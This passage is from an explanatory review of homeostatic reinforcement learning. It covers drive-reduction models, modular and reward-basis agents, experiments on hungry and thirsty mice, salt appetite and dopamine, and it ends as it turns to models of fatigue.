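With γ = 0.9, doing nothing gives a total reward of −0.36, while warming up by one degree gives −0.19. The best amount of warming, k, is 2γ/(1 + γ), or about 0.95 degrees. As γ approaches 1, the best k approaches half of the coming drop, which is Keramati and Gutkin's answer. At exactly γ = 1, every k gives a total of zero, so the animal has no reason to prepare.

Keramati and Gutkin also simulated a 1980 experiment in which rats learned to tolerate the cooling effect of alcohol. Every day the rats got a distinctive cue and then an injection of ethanol, and the experimenters measured their temperature four times over the next two hours. It fell well below normal on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. The cue evidently now triggered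 a warming response. After four days of the cue alone, this response had weakened, and the next injection cooled the rats more than the previous one had.

After the cue, the simulated agent could either start a warming response or do nothing. An hour later, the ethanol lowered its temperature whichever it had chosen, and its reward was the discounted fall in drive over the following 24 hours. On average across 500 agents, the warming response became more common and the temperature drop shrank. Without the ethanol, trained agents overheated, as the rats had.

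The simulation shows that drive reduction is enough to select a warming response that the agent already has. It explains the gradual improvement less convincingly, since each agent could only switch a fixed response on or off. *Gradual proactive regulation of body state by reinforcement learning of homeostasis*, a later preprint on the same experiment, similarly argues that earlier models had no mechanism for fine adjustment from trial to trial or for learning that the cue no longer matters. The preprint's model gives bad outcomes more weight than good ones and adds a unit that suppresses the response in some contexts. It reproduces both the gradual tolerance and the rapid relearning when the ethanol returns.

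Rewards such as money, or a light that comes on before food, relieve no bodily need themselves. A reinforcement learning agent can still learn to value them, because the value of a situation includes the rewards the agent expects to follow. If a light always comes one step before a mouthful worth 20, an agent with γ = 0.9 learns to value the light at 18. This explains why a hungry animal works for the light. It does not explain rewards that lead to no bodily benefit, and Keramati and Gutkin say extending the theory to social rewards and novelty remains an open problem.

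Hull's critics also found that food often isn't rewarding if it bypasses the mouth. Rats quickly learned to run down an alley for milk they could drink, but not for milk delivered straight to the stomach, although both relieve hunger. Keramati and Gutkin reply that the animal estimates what food will do for it from taste and other sensations. If K̂ is this estimate, the reward is

r = D(H) − D(H + K̂)

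while the body changes by the true amount K. The reward can then arrive with the taste, hours before digestion, and food that the animal can't taste has an estimated effect of zero.

They tested this assumption against an experiment by McFarland, who taught thirsty animals to peck a green key for water. He then stopped the green key from giving water and introduced a yellow one. For half the animals, the yellow key gave water by mouth, and for the others it sent the same amount into the stomach through a tube. Both groups stopped pecking the green key. The animals that could drink pecked the yellow key more and more, then gradually stopped, while the animals with the tube never learned to peck it.

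The simulation produced the same curves. The drinking agent pecked more as it learned what the yellow key did, then less as it reached its set point. A standard reinforcement learning model explains only the rise, and a model with only a thirst signal explains only the fall. Reproducing the tube's failure is less impressive, because Keramati and Gutkin built that result in by setting the estimated effect of untasted water to zero.

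McFarland also varied how much of the water came by mouth and how much by tube, and the animals stopped after the same total amount each time. The simulated agents did too, because their true water level determined when they were full. An agent that got half its water through the tube pecked more slowly, since each peck seemed to bring only half as much. Keramati and Gutkin therefore predict that animals will become full faster when more of the water comes by mouth.

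Estimating from taste also explains why animals like saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories, because they overestimate its benefit. Saccharin should lose its appeal if animals correct their estimates with experience, but it may not if evolution has fixed them. The theory allows either, so predicting which will happen requires separate evidence about how the estimates change. The stability proof holds only if the estimates are right on average.

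### Food that is too good to stop eating

A drive-reducing agent with accurate estimates stops eating at about its set point. People and animals often eat past that point when the food is rich or sweet. To account for this, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus T for very palatable food, which doesn't depend on the drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K) + T

Suppose the original goat has no hunger left. A bite of plain hay would give it a surplus of 2 and a reward of −4. If the farmer sweetens the hay and the sweetness adds T = 8 to the reward, the same bite gives a reward of 4, so the goat eats it. The next bite would raise the surplus from 2 to 4 and give a reward of 4 − 16 + 8 = −4, so the goat stops.

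Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents behaved in the same way. Starting from a large deficit, agents with plain food settled at the set point, while agents with palatable food of equal nutritional value settled above it. Agents with access to both foods preferred the palatable one and also settled above the set point.

For a single need with a squared drive, they showed that the bonus has exactly the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K), or as making the agent underestimate its own level by that amount. For the goat, the amount is 8/4 = 2. An observer who watches it eat only sweet hay can't tell whether it enjoys the taste, has a higher set point or feels hungrier than it is. Offering plain hay would help, because a goat with a raised set point or a faulty sense of hunger should overeat it too.

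The bonus weakens the theory, because drive reduction does not predict how large T should be, and an agent that pursues the bonus no longer keeps its drive as low as possible.

### Other ways to make reward depend on need

Many earlier models simply multiply the size of an outcome by how deprived the animal is. With a squared drive, lowering a deficit of x by k is worth

x² − (x − k)² = 2xk − k²

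A multiplicative model keeps only the 2xk. Keramati and Gutkin show that this is a linear approximation to their model, close for small mouthfuls but not for large portions. To an animal with a deficit of 2, a portion of 6 is worth 24 in the multiplicative model and −12 in theirs, because it overshoots the set point by 4. They propose using this difference to test the models. The experimenter would have to prevent the animal from leaving food uneaten, since it would otherwise stop at 2. The multiplicative models also leave out risk aversion and the effect of one need on another.

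In the theory of incentive salience, associated with the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, an animal learns the value of things as if it were always in a standard state. When it later meets a cue, it multiplies the learned value by a factor for its current need. How strongly the cue motivates the animal can therefore change as soon as the need does, with no new learning. Keramati and Gutkin argue that this can't explain the rats' tolerance to ethanol, because the rat's temperature is still normal when the cue appears, so there is no current need to motivate warming.

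Some researchers doubt that the body has set points. They think a stable weight may be only a settling point, where opposing influences on the body balance. Keramati and Gutkin answer that one can describe such a system with an energy function whose lowest point is the settling point, and treat that function as the drive. This works as a description of one environment. But if richer food shifts the balance, a settling point moves with it, while a defended set point should pull the animal back. The two views therefore predict different behavior after the change, even if they fit equally well before it.

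In theories of allostasis, or predictive regulation, an animal prepares for an expected demand by shifting its set point in advance. Keramati and Gutkin read these theories as allowing only reflexes, such as shivering, and predict that animals can also learn an arbitrary action, such as pressing a lever for warmth when a cue signals cold.

Another of Keramati and Gutkin's predictions distinguishes their theory from simple feedback models, in which an animal acts whenever an internal level falls below its set point. Suppose a lever delivers 1 gram of food per press for an hour and then only 0.125 grams. A feedback model predicts that the animal will switch directly from slow, steady pressing to fast, steady pressing. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, the agent waits as long as usual, finds the next portion far too small, presses in a quick burst until it reaches the set point, and then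 settles to a steady rate slower than the burst.

### One learner or several?

The simulations so far have few states and few actions. In a richer world, a single learner would have much more to learn, because the reward depends on the internal state and the agent has to learn what to do in every combination of place and need. With 100 places and four needs at ten levels each, there are a million combinations. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledged in 2011 that learning is impractical with so many combinations, and suggested exploiting the fact that an animal's hunger doesn't affect where a step takes it.

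They also considered how habits could adapt to a sudden change of need. On their account, a habit stores a value for each action but not what the action produces. If the drive doubles, the animal can double all its stored values. This adjustment is exact only if every deviation has grown in the same proportion. It also leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged, so a rat that formed its habits when thirsty would respond to hunger by seeking water more vigorously.

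An agent that learns by trial and error must survive its errors while it learns. Keramati and Gutkin started simulated agents 30 units from the set point, with no prior knowledge, and let them move one unit in either direction at each step. Among 100,000 agents over 1,500 steps, none went further than 61 units from the set point. A long run of random steps in the same direction is unlikely, and whenever an agent returns to a level it has visited, it has already learned that moving away from the set point is punishing. This depends on the steps being small and reversible, so it would not protect an agent from a poison that kills at the first mouthful.

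*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) tests whether an agent does better with a separate learner for each need. The agent moved around a grid containing four resources. It could see the resources in the nine squares around it and its four internal levels, which fell a little at every step. All four levels started at 0.5 and had a set point of 5. The agent had a single life of 30,000 steps, so it had to learn while its levels were falling.

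In one version, a single neural network learned the value of each move from the total fall in drive. The other version used four smaller networks, which together had about as many parameters as the single network. Each was rewarded only for its own resource and estimated a value for each of the four possible moves. The agent added up the four networks' values for each move and usually took the move with the highest total.

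The modular agent reached its set points sooner and needed almost no deliberate exploration. The single network did better the longer it moved at random at the start, but the modular agent did at least as well as the best single network with almost no random moves. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each network explores while another is directing the agent. When the agent looks for food, the water network learns about places it would not have chosen.

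Halfway through the experiment, the researchers fixed the fourth internal level at 20, a value neither agent had encountered. The modular agent kept its other three levels steady, while the single network's levels were disturbed and did not clearly recover.

However, this comparison changed the reward as well as the number of learners. Dulberg and colleagues used n = 4 and m = 2. For a single need, the drive is then the square of its deviation, so the four networks together were rewarded for reducing a plain sum of squares, like the original goat. The single network was rewarded for reducing the square root of summed fourth powers, in which one large deviation shrinks the reward for correcting any other. Fixing the fourth level at 20 left it permanently 15 above its set point. By the published formula, correcting a deviation of 1 in another need earns a reward of 1 when all the rest are at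 their set points, but only about 0.002 once the fourth level is fixed at 20. That reward would still favor the right moves, but it would be much harder to learn from. Training the single network on the sum of squares would show how much of the difference comes from having separate learners.

A later paper by the same group, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports the same advantages in a wider range of environments, including changing ones. It also finds that modular agents cope better with a growing number of conflicting needs, and suggests this may be why people have often described themselves as having several selves.

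A modular agent doesn't fit neatly into either explanation of apparent goal switching. It has several reward functions, as in a switching-reward model, but all four networks contribute to every move, and no hidden mode selects one of the reward functions. An observer who saw the agent go to food and then to water might infer that its goal had changed, when only the balance between the networks had changed.

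Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, proposed another way to divide the work. Their agent learns a separate value Vᵢ for each kind of reward, such as food or water, and applies its current needs only when it chooses. The value of a state s is

V(s) = m₁V₁(s) + m₂V₂(s) + …

where each weight mᵢ is the strength of a current need. Suppose one path leads to food with a learned value of 10 and another to water with a learned value of 8. With both weights at 1, the agent takes the path to food. If a salty meal doubles the weight on water, that path is now worth 16, and the agent changes direction without having to drink first. Rats deprived of salt for the first time seem to make this kind of immediate adjustment.

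Millidge and colleagues argue that a homeostatic agent with a single learned value can't update that value as soon as its internal state changes, because it would have to experience the reward again in the new state. That is true of an agent that stores only the value of each action. But an agent that predicts the outcome of each action could compute a new value immediately by applying Keramati and Gutkin's formula to the predicted outcome and its new internal state.

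The method also needs little memory. In a room of 36 squares with three kinds of object, it stores 36 × 3 = 108 values, while the successor representation, an alternative that stores how often the agent expects to visit each square from every other, needs 36 × 36 = 1,296. The two performed about equally well when Millidge and colleagues changed which object was valuable, and both did better than a learner with a single value.

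But the formula multiplies all future rewards by current needs. The driver who isn't hungry now but will be in five hours would give food a weight near zero and leave without a sandwich. Reward bases therefore let an agent respond quickly to new needs, but they don't account for preparation for future needs, which homeostatic reinforcement learning explains well. An agent could do both if it also predicted how its weights would change.

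### Agents with simulated bodies

Recent work has applied homeostatic reward to agents with more realistic bodies. In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) simulated an agent that had to keep two resources at different set points while coping with muscle fatigue and lack of sleep. The agent could walk, run, consume a resource or rest, and it learned to regulate its resources without a preset order of priority among its needs.

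Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, trained a simulated four-legged animal to collect two nutrients, red and blue. Its reward was the fall in the sum of squared deviations from the target nutrient levels, minus small penalties for effort and poor posture. It had to learn to control its eight joints to reach food. Yoshida and colleagues then tested how it behaved when every food had the wrong mix of nutrients, so that it could not get the right amount of both.

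An animal that needs 10 units each of a red and a blue nutrient cannot get exactly that if its only food contains twice as much red as blue. Biologists have described three ways real animals compromise.

| Compromise | Red eaten | Blue eaten | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest distance | 12 | 6 | get as near as possible to 10 and 10 |
| Equal distance | 13.3 | 6.7 | make the excess of red equal the shortage of blue |
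| No interaction | 20 | 10 | get enough blue, whatever happens to red |

Yoshida and colleagues produced all three patterns with the same reward formula by changing only the metabolism. When both nutrients ran down independently, the animals came close to the first pattern. When their bodies could convert a surplus of one nutrient to cover a shortage of the other, they followed the second. When their bodies kept red constant whatever they ate, they followed the third. However, animals in the first group ate too much when the food was very rich in red, possibly because they had learned in training to keep collecting food when short of blue.

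They also returned to the first metabolism and increased the reward's weight on blue up to 16 times its weight on red. As they did, the animal's behavior moved from the first pattern toward the third. So an animal that ignores its red intake may have a body that disposes of any excess or a reward that gives red little weight. We can't tell which from its food choices alone, but we might by measuring red in its body.

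A homeostatic agent can also fail because it doesn't remember enough about the world. Yoshida (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation*, gave an agent one internal variable, energy, and three places to look for food. Only one place had food at a time, and the food occasionally moved. An agent that saw only its own energy level didn't survive for long unless the food stayed put. An agent with a memory, which also saw its last action, learned to search again when the food moved and survived much longer. Hunger determined when this agent needed to eat, but its moves from place to place depended on where it had last found food, so an observer would be wrong to explain those moves by a change in its needs or reward.

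## Do hungry and thirsty animals behave as the theory says?

The goat switched between hay and water because each mouthful changed what it lacked most. To test whether real animals do the same, researchers have to make them both hungry and thirsty and put food and water equally close. Aristotle asked whether a person in that position would stay stuck between the two, and later philosophers replaced the person with a donkey, known as Buridan's ass. Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) tested mice in this situation in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*.

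### Mice between two spouts

The experiment used 15 female mice, kept short of both food and water, in 22 sessions. Each mouse sat with its head held still in front of two spouts, one for water and one for salted liquid food, both within reach of its tongue. Every few seconds it smelled one of two odors. On two thirds of trials, the odor meant food and water were both available, and the mouse got a drop of about 5 microliters from whichever spout it licked first. The other odor meant licking would produce nothing. A session lasted hundreds of trials, until the mouse had had enough of both food and water.

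The salt was meant to stop the food from quenching thirst. It might also have made the mice thirsty enough to switch to water, but the number of food drops in one run did not predict the number of water drops in the next.

Richman and colleagues compared the mice with three simple strategies. A mouse that ranked its needs would satisfy one completely before turning to the other. A mouse that always served its larger need would work on that need until the two were equal, then alternate regularly between them, with some lag because food and water take time to act. A mouse that chose at random would show no pattern.

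The mice did none of these things. They took a long run of drops from one spout, switched suddenly, and took a long run from the other. The lengths of these bouts were irregular and fitted a geometric distribution, which is what one gets if the chance of switching is the same at every choice, however long the bout has already lasted:

P(bout of length k) = (1 − p)^(k−1) × p

The best fit was p = 0.061, so the average bout was 1/0.061, or about 16 choices. With that value, half of all bouts end within 11 choices and about 13% last more than 32.

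Holding a mouse's head still might make it behave oddly, so the researchers also let six mice run free in a chamber. Each lever was on the opposite wall from the spout it controlled. On every trip, the mice passed through the center, which was equally far from the food and water levers. No odor signaled when to choose. The mice still fed and drank in irregular bouts, with p = 0.097, or about 10 choices per bout on average.

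### How much did need matter?

Nobody can read a mouse's thirst off a dial. Richman and colleagues measured it backward, from what the mouse went on to consume. Thirst at a given moment was the number of water drops the mouse would still take before the session ended, divided by the total that a hungry and thirsty mouse typically takes. They defined hunger in the same way and combined the two:

relative need = (thirst − hunger) / (thirst + hunger)

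Relative need runs from −1 for a mouse that is only hungry to +1 for one that is only thirsty. The share of water choices rose linearly with relative need, with a slope of 0.426 and an R² of 0.92. That R² describes averages over many choices. The mouse's previous choice predicted a single choice significantly better than its needs did. When the needs were roughly balanced, the mouse repeated its last choice more than 90% of the time, and the repeat rate generally stayed above 80% even when they were not.

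Need can have a large effect on an animal's average choices and little effect from one choice to the next, because small changes in persistence add up. Suppose a mouse with balanced needs repeats either choice 93% of the time. Moderate thirst raises this to 96% for water and lowers it to 90% for food, so the mouse's last choice still predicts its next one very well. But it now leaves the water spout after 4% of its choices there and the food spout after 10%, so in the long run 10/14 of its choices, or 71%, are for water.

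The backward measure makes the straight line weaker evidence than it looks. Leaving aside the division by typical totals, a shuffled deck with 60 water cards and 20 food cards has a "relative need" of (60 − 20)/80 = 0.5, and the chance that the next card is water is 75%. In general the chance is 0.5 + 0.5 × relative need, so the deck gives a straight line with a slope of 0.5 even though it has no needs. A similar slope in mice therefore can't by itself show that thirst makes them drink.

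On the other hand, the last choice was a better predictor than need, even though the backward measure should have favored need. The researchers calculated that measure partly from the same choices it had to predict.

Experiments that change an animal's needs give better evidence that need matters. Mice deprived only of food mostly chose food, and mice deprived only of water mostly chose water, though each group had just three mice. Richman and colleagues also created thirst artificially. They made certain neurons in the subfornical organ, a brain area that detects when the blood is too concentrated, sensitive to light, and switched them on for ten seconds at a time. Two mice that had eaten and drunk their fill often began to take water, and two that were hungry but not thirsty often switched from food to water. Neither response happened every time, and mice that started drinking tended to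 continue for at least ten seconds after the light went off.

### A goal in the brain before the choice

If a mouse repeats its choices because it is in a lasting state, that state should be visible in its brain before it chooses. Richman and colleagues recorded from hundreds of neurons at once in seven mice, using four probes that ran through the frontal cortex, striatum, thalamus, hypothalamus and midbrain. They examined neural activity during the second before each odor, when the mouse could not know which odor was coming or when.

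About 20% of the neurons fired differently in that second depending on whether the mouse would next choose food or water. These neurons were spread over many regions, and their combined activity predicted the choice with high accuracy. Small movements of the mouse's face and body also predicted it, but less well.

Just before a switch, the neurons' activity drifted toward the middle between the food pattern and the water pattern, and it predicted the next choice less well. The researchers could use this drift to predict that a switch was likely. The drift is also evidence against the possibility that the neurons were simply registering the last reward, which would also have predicted the next choice because the animal repeated its choices so often. In that case, their activity just before a switch should have looked the same as at any other time in the bout.

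They then tested whether thirst moves this activity when there is nothing to choose. With the spouts out of reach and no odors, they switched on the thirst neurons a total of 61 times in two mice. On average, activity moved toward the pattern that preceded water choices and faded slowly afterward. In some of the ten-second periods it moved a long way and stayed there, and in others it hardly moved.

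Richman told Stanford University that thirst and hunger influence the mouse's current goal but "don't act as direct forces on behavior." On this view, the mouse usually has either food or water as its goal before it gets the chance to choose between them.

### The landscape model

The model built on this idea treats the mouse's goal as a ball rolling on a hilly surface, with one hollow for food, one for water and one for everything else the mouse needs. Thirst deepens the water hollow and hunger deepens the food hollow. The ball tends to roll downhill, but random jolts sometimes carry it into another hollow. When the odor arrives, the mouse licks for whatever the ball's current hollow represents.

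If x is the ball's position, T is thirst and H is hunger, the height of the surface is

U(x) = −log[s × T × φ_w(x) + s × H × φ_f(x) + φ_o(x)]

where φ_w, φ_f and φ_o are bell curves centered on the water, food and "other" hollows. (The published formula puts the minus sign inside the logarithm, which is evidently a slip.) In each short time step dt, the ball moves by

−g × (slope of U) × dt + n × √dt × (a random draw from a bell curve)

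Richman and colleagues fitted three parameters to the behavior: g, the strength of the downhill pull (2.44); n, the strength of the jolts (2.74); and s, the weight of hunger and thirst against other needs (6.49). The simulated mouse switches too often between spouts if n is too large and gets stuck at one if g is too large. They set the other parameters by hand, including the positions and widths of the hollows and the delay before a drop reduces the need.

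Simulated mice produced bouts of the right lengths and repeated their choices at about the right rate. That is reassuring, but the researchers had fitted the model to the same choices. A more interesting prediction concerns waiting. The jolts continue while nothing is happening, so a mouse that waits longer between choices should be more likely to switch, even though its needs have not changed. With balanced needs, if the ball crosses the ridge in either direction at a rate of ω per second, the chance that it is on the other side after t seconds is

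½ × (1 − e^(−2ωt))

With ω = 0.01, the predicted chance of switching is about 5% after five seconds and 23% after thirty. The waits varied because the number of no-reward odors between choices was random, and the mice did switch more often after longer waits. The predictions agreed moderately with the data (R² = 0.41).

The model's fit to the thirst-stimulation results is not a fully independent test. For those simulations, the researchers multiplied g by 3.3 because that value gave the best match. They report that the original value of g gave similar behavior but a looser quantitative fit.

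They also compared the model with one in which the jolts are too weak to cause a switch and an outside signal pushes the ball across. Random drift fitted the brain recordings better, but the alternative assumed that every push succeeded. Noisier pushes would have to come more often, which would make the two models harder to tell apart. The recordings also covered only a small part of the brain, so they may have missed a region that triggers switches.

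### Does the mouse's reward switch?

These results count against the simplest version of the theory. The goat, which always took whatever earned it the most reward at that moment, formed bouts only when it had to cross the pen. A mouse with two spouts within reach doesn't have to travel between them, so this version predicts that it won't form bouts.

Changing spouts might carry some other penalty, such as the effort of changing a routine. A penalty alone would explain why the mice stay, but not why they leave so unpredictably, since the goat always left the hay at the same combination of hunger and thirst. Random error alone would make the switches unpredictable, but the mice would switch too often. When its needs were equal, a mouse that chose by value with some random error would repeat its last choice only half the time, so its bouts would average two choices.

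A fixed reward with both features can reproduce the bouts. Suppose that at equal needs the mouse repeats its last choice with probability 1/(1 + e^(−c)), where c is the penalty for changing relative to the amount of randomness. With c = 2.7, the mouse repeats itself about 94% of the time, and its bouts are irregular, averaging 16 choices. But a constant penalty does not explain why mice switch more after a longer wait. A penalty that faded with time would explain this, but the mouse would then need a lasting internal trace of what it had been doing, which is close to the goal state that Richman and colleagues propose. Cross-inhibition between hunger and thirst, with some noise, could also maintain such a state.

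A switching-reward model describes the bouts naturally, with a food mode, a water mode and a small chance of changing between them. But the model must also include need, because constant switching probabilities would not predict that a water-deprived mouse favors water or that a full mouse stops, and they could not explain the effect of the thirst neurons.

It is harder to tell whether the mode changes what is good for the mouse or only what it pursues. If the reward switches, a drop of water should be worth little to the mouse during a feeding bout, whereas if the reward is fixed, the drop should be worth as much as the mouse's thirst implies, even though the mouse isn't pursuing water at the moment. Choices between the spouts can't distinguish these possibilities, but an experimenter could give the mouse an unexpected drop of water during a feeding bout, measure how eagerly it drinks or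 how its reward system responds, and repeat the test during a drinking bout. Without such a test, the simplest explanation seems to combine a fixed reward that depends on hunger and thirst with a persistent, noisy goal state that determines which need the mouse serves now. This adds a hidden mode to the way the mouse chooses, but doesn't require a second reward function.

### Other animals and newer studies

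More recent work broadly fits the theory but rarely repeats the critical condition, in which an animal has two bodily needs at once and equal access to relief from both. *Behavior choices amongst grooming, feeding, and courting in Drosophila show contextual flexibility* (2025) comes fairly close. Fruit flies that had gone without food for 24 hours and were then covered in dust alternated between eating and grooming, and spent less time on each than flies that were only hungry or only dusty. However, dust is an external stimulus that stays on the fly until the fly removes it, so an observer can see one of the two causes of the behavior.

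The later version of the study, *Behavior choices amongst grooming, feeding and courting in Drosophila show contextual flexibility*, proposes that the flies alternate because each action satisfies one of the competing drives. It also says that the drives may simply fade at different speeds, or that the behaviors may depend differently on arousal. Genetically uniform flies in the same conditions differed considerably in their choices.

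Studies of mice have begun to separate the signals involved. *A normative framework dissociates need and motivation in hypothalamic neurons* (2024) models need and motivation as different quantities, represented by different groups of neurons, and reports that switching neurons on and off with light changed behavior with the timing the model predicted. According to the Max Planck Society's *Thirst and hunger neurons*, one group of cells in the amygdala regulates only drinking, while another affects both drinking and eating. Both results make it plausible that hunger and thirst affect behavior through intermediate stages, where a goal state could form, but neither shows how an animal that is both hungry and thirsty decides when to switch. *Balancing acts*, a 2026 review, notes that researchers know far more about the separate circuits for feeding, anxiety and social behavior than about how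 the brain coordinates them to switch from one behavior to another.

### Feeding an animal until it stops wanting a food

Homeostatic theory also holds that the value of food depends on hunger, so that value should change when hunger does, even if the animal has had no chance to learn this by trial and error.

Psychologists test this with devaluation experiments. In a common design, a rat learns to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another. The experimenter then lets it eat as much as it wants of one food and gives it both the lever and the chain, but neither delivers food during the test. The rat can't learn anything new about the results of its actions during the test, so a change in behavior must come from what it already knows. Rats typically work less for the food they have just eaten and keep working for the other.

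This shows that the rat knows which action leads to which food and combines that knowledge with the food's present value. General fullness can't explain the result, because it would reduce both actions. But the result doesn't quite show that the value changes without experience, because the rat was tasting the food as it filled up and could have noticed enjoying it less.

Well-practiced animals sometimes ignore the change altogether. In 1982 the psychologist Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets and then made the pellets unattractive by pairing them with illness. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less afterward, while rats that had earned 500 pressed as much as ever. Researchers call this a habit, and an animal can also keep pressing out of habit when it is full. An observer who saw only the presses would wrongly conclude that the animal still wanted the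 food. It is unclear how general the effect of practice is. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce habits in people by training them for longer.

### A salt cue that turns attractive overnight

A cleaner test would give an animal a need it has never had. A need for salt is suitable because laboratory rats get plenty of salt in their food and normally never run short. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, used a 9% salt solution, which is about three times as salty as seawater and disgusting to rats.

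Researchers fitted 12 female rats with tubes that squirted liquid into their mouths. One metal lever slid out of the wall with a particular sound before each squirt of a salt solution. Another lever, with a different sound, came before a squirt of sugar solution, and a third was followed by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

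One night the rats got injections that imitate a severe lack of sodium. The next day, the levers appeared without any liquid. The first time the salt lever came out, the rats went to it, sniffed it and nibbled it within seconds, although salt at this strength had always tasted disgusting to them. They pressed it more than ten times as often as on any earlier day. Their response to the sugar lever did not change, and they still ignored the third lever, so the injections had not simply made them more active or more interested in levers.

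When the rats tasted the salt solution again later that day, they licked their paws and stuck out their tongues, as they do for sweet things. After five days of recovery, the salt lever had lost much of its attraction. This reversal is weaker evidence than the first result, because by then the rats had tasted the strong solution while depleted and had been drinking a milder one as they recovered.

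An animal that had stored only a value for each lever could not have behaved this way, since the stored value of the salt lever was negative. Multiplying that value by the strength of the need would not help either. A value of −3 multiplied by any positive number is still negative. The version of incentive salience theory that Robinson and Berridge use for salt, developed in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009), therefore adds a term for the current state:

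value of the cue now = learned value + log κ

In the state in which the rat learned, κ is 1 and its logarithm is zero. When the rat is short of salt, κ is much larger than 1, and a learned value of −3 can become positive.

Homeostatic reinforcement learning predicts the change of sign without an extra term, provided that the rat remembers what the lever leads to. If drive is the square of the distance from the set point and a squirt raises sodium by 2 units, the squirt is worth 0 − 4 = −4 to a rat at its set point and 36 − 16 = 20 to a rat 6 units short. Robinson and Berridge likewise conclude that the rats must have remembered the saltiness itself, and not just how unpleasant it was. The rats must also have had some built-in connection between lacking sodium and wanting salt, because they had no chance to learn it.

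The effect may not extend to everything an animal does. Robinson and Berridge's rats did not have to do anything to get the salt. In several earlier experiments, rats that had learned to perform an action for salt did not perform it more when they first became depleted, but only after tasting salt in that state. In others, depleted rats immediately pressed a lever associated with salt more often. Robinson and Berridge suggest that the result depends on whether there is a distinctive cue, because such a cue can become attractive in itself, while a decision based on remembered outcomes starts from the memory that salt was horrible. If so, a rat can be drawn to a salt lever at once and still have to learn that working for salt is worthwhile.

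### What dopamine neurons do when needs change

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire in short bursts when something turns out better than expected, and many researchers think these bursts teach the animal what is worth doing. If reward depends on need, these bursts should also depend on need. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports recordings from rats tasting a salty solution. When the rats had enough sodium, the taste lowered their dopamine neurons' activity below its resting level. When the rats were depleted of sodium, the same taste produced peaks larger than those the researchers had seen for sugar.

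Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, asked whether Keramati and Gutkin's formula could account for such results. They simulated rats with a single internal variable, sodium level. Each rat's reward for a drink was the fall in drive it expected from the taste, minus a small penalty for effort. The difference between this reward and the value the rat had learned to expect represented the dopamine signal.

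They fitted the simulation to an earlier experiment in which depleted rats had two bottles for ten minutes and took only about a tenth of their drink from the bottle with potassium salt and the rest from the one with sodium. After fitting, the simulated rats' dopamine signals grew with deprivation and shrank as the rats filled up, as in real animals. The simulated rats also drank sodium and lithium salts equally, as real rats do.

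The dopamine result counts in the theory's favor, because the researchers had fitted the simulation only to drinking. The lithium result is weak evidence, since they had given both salts the same expected benefit because the two taste alike. The simulated rats would also fail the lever test. They choose by the stored values of their actions, which change only after another drink, so they would still avoid the salt on the first morning of depletion. In this they resemble the rats that had to taste the salt again before they would work for it.

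Salt is an unusual case because it goes from repellent to attractive. Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary hunger and thirst in *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*. They taught 11 mice that one tone meant food was available at one port and another tone meant water was available at a second port, then tested them after a night without food or a night without water.

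| Deprived of | Food trials completed | Water trials completed | Dopamine peak after food tone | Dopamine peak after water tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 68% | 29% | 7.6 | 4.6 |
| Water | 28% | 70% | 4.4 | 8.4 |

The peaks are in standard deviations of the recorded signal. In a further experiment, most of the individual neurons examined responded to both tones, so the same cells seem to signal both rewards, more strongly for the one the mouse needs. Activating hunger-promoting neurons in mice that had eaten freely increased the response to the food tone but not to the water tone.

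This is what we would expect if reward depends on internal state, but it doesn't show that the change happens without learning. The mice were somewhat short of both food and water during training, so they had already heard both tones while hungry and thirsty. The researchers also never tested them with both needs at full strength, so the recordings can't show whether the water tone loses its effect on a thirsty mouse that is eating. Combining these two tones with the two-spout experiment would directly test whether a mouse's reward changes along with its goal.

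## Can fatigue and boredom be treated as needs like hunger?

An experimenter can make a mouse hungry by withholding food for a known number of hours, then see how much it eats before it stops. Hunger is easy to model because it involves a quantity that the experimenter can change, a level at which the animal stops seeking more, and an act that restores that level. It isn't obvious that fatigue and boredom have all three.

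Rest relieves fatigue as eating relieves hunger. The natural set point for fatigue is zero, because nobody tries to maintain a certain amount of tiredness. Someone whose only need was to avoid fatigue would always rest, so a model of fatigue has to include a separate reward for working.

The hardest part is identifying the quantity being regulated. For mental fatigue, a popular candidate was glucose, on the theory that demanding tasks use it up. Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021) reject this in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*. They see no clear relation between glucose levels and the ability to control one's thinking. Vision also accounts for some of the brain's largest demands for glucose, so if the theory were right, recognizing faces should be more tiring than multi-digit arithmetic.

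### When people stop for a rest

Researchers can infer something about fatigue from the timing of work and rest, even without measuring it directly. In an experiment first published in 2013, Florent Meyniel and colleagues gave 38 people a handgrip and a series of 30-second periods in which to earn money. Pay was proportional to the time spent squeezing above a target force. The researchers varied the rate of pay and set the target at 70, 80 or 90% of the person's maximum force, without telling them which. People couldn't hold these forces for 30 seconds, so they alternated between squeezing and resting as they liked.

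Meyniel, Safra and Pessiglione (2014), in *How the Brain Decides When to Work and When to Rest*, explain the alternation with a single variable, which they call cost evidence. It rises at a steady rate S_E during effort and falls at a steady rate S_R during rest. The person stops when it reaches an upper bound and starts again when it reaches a lower one. If A is the distance between the bounds, then

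length of an effort = A / S_E

length of a rest = A / S_R

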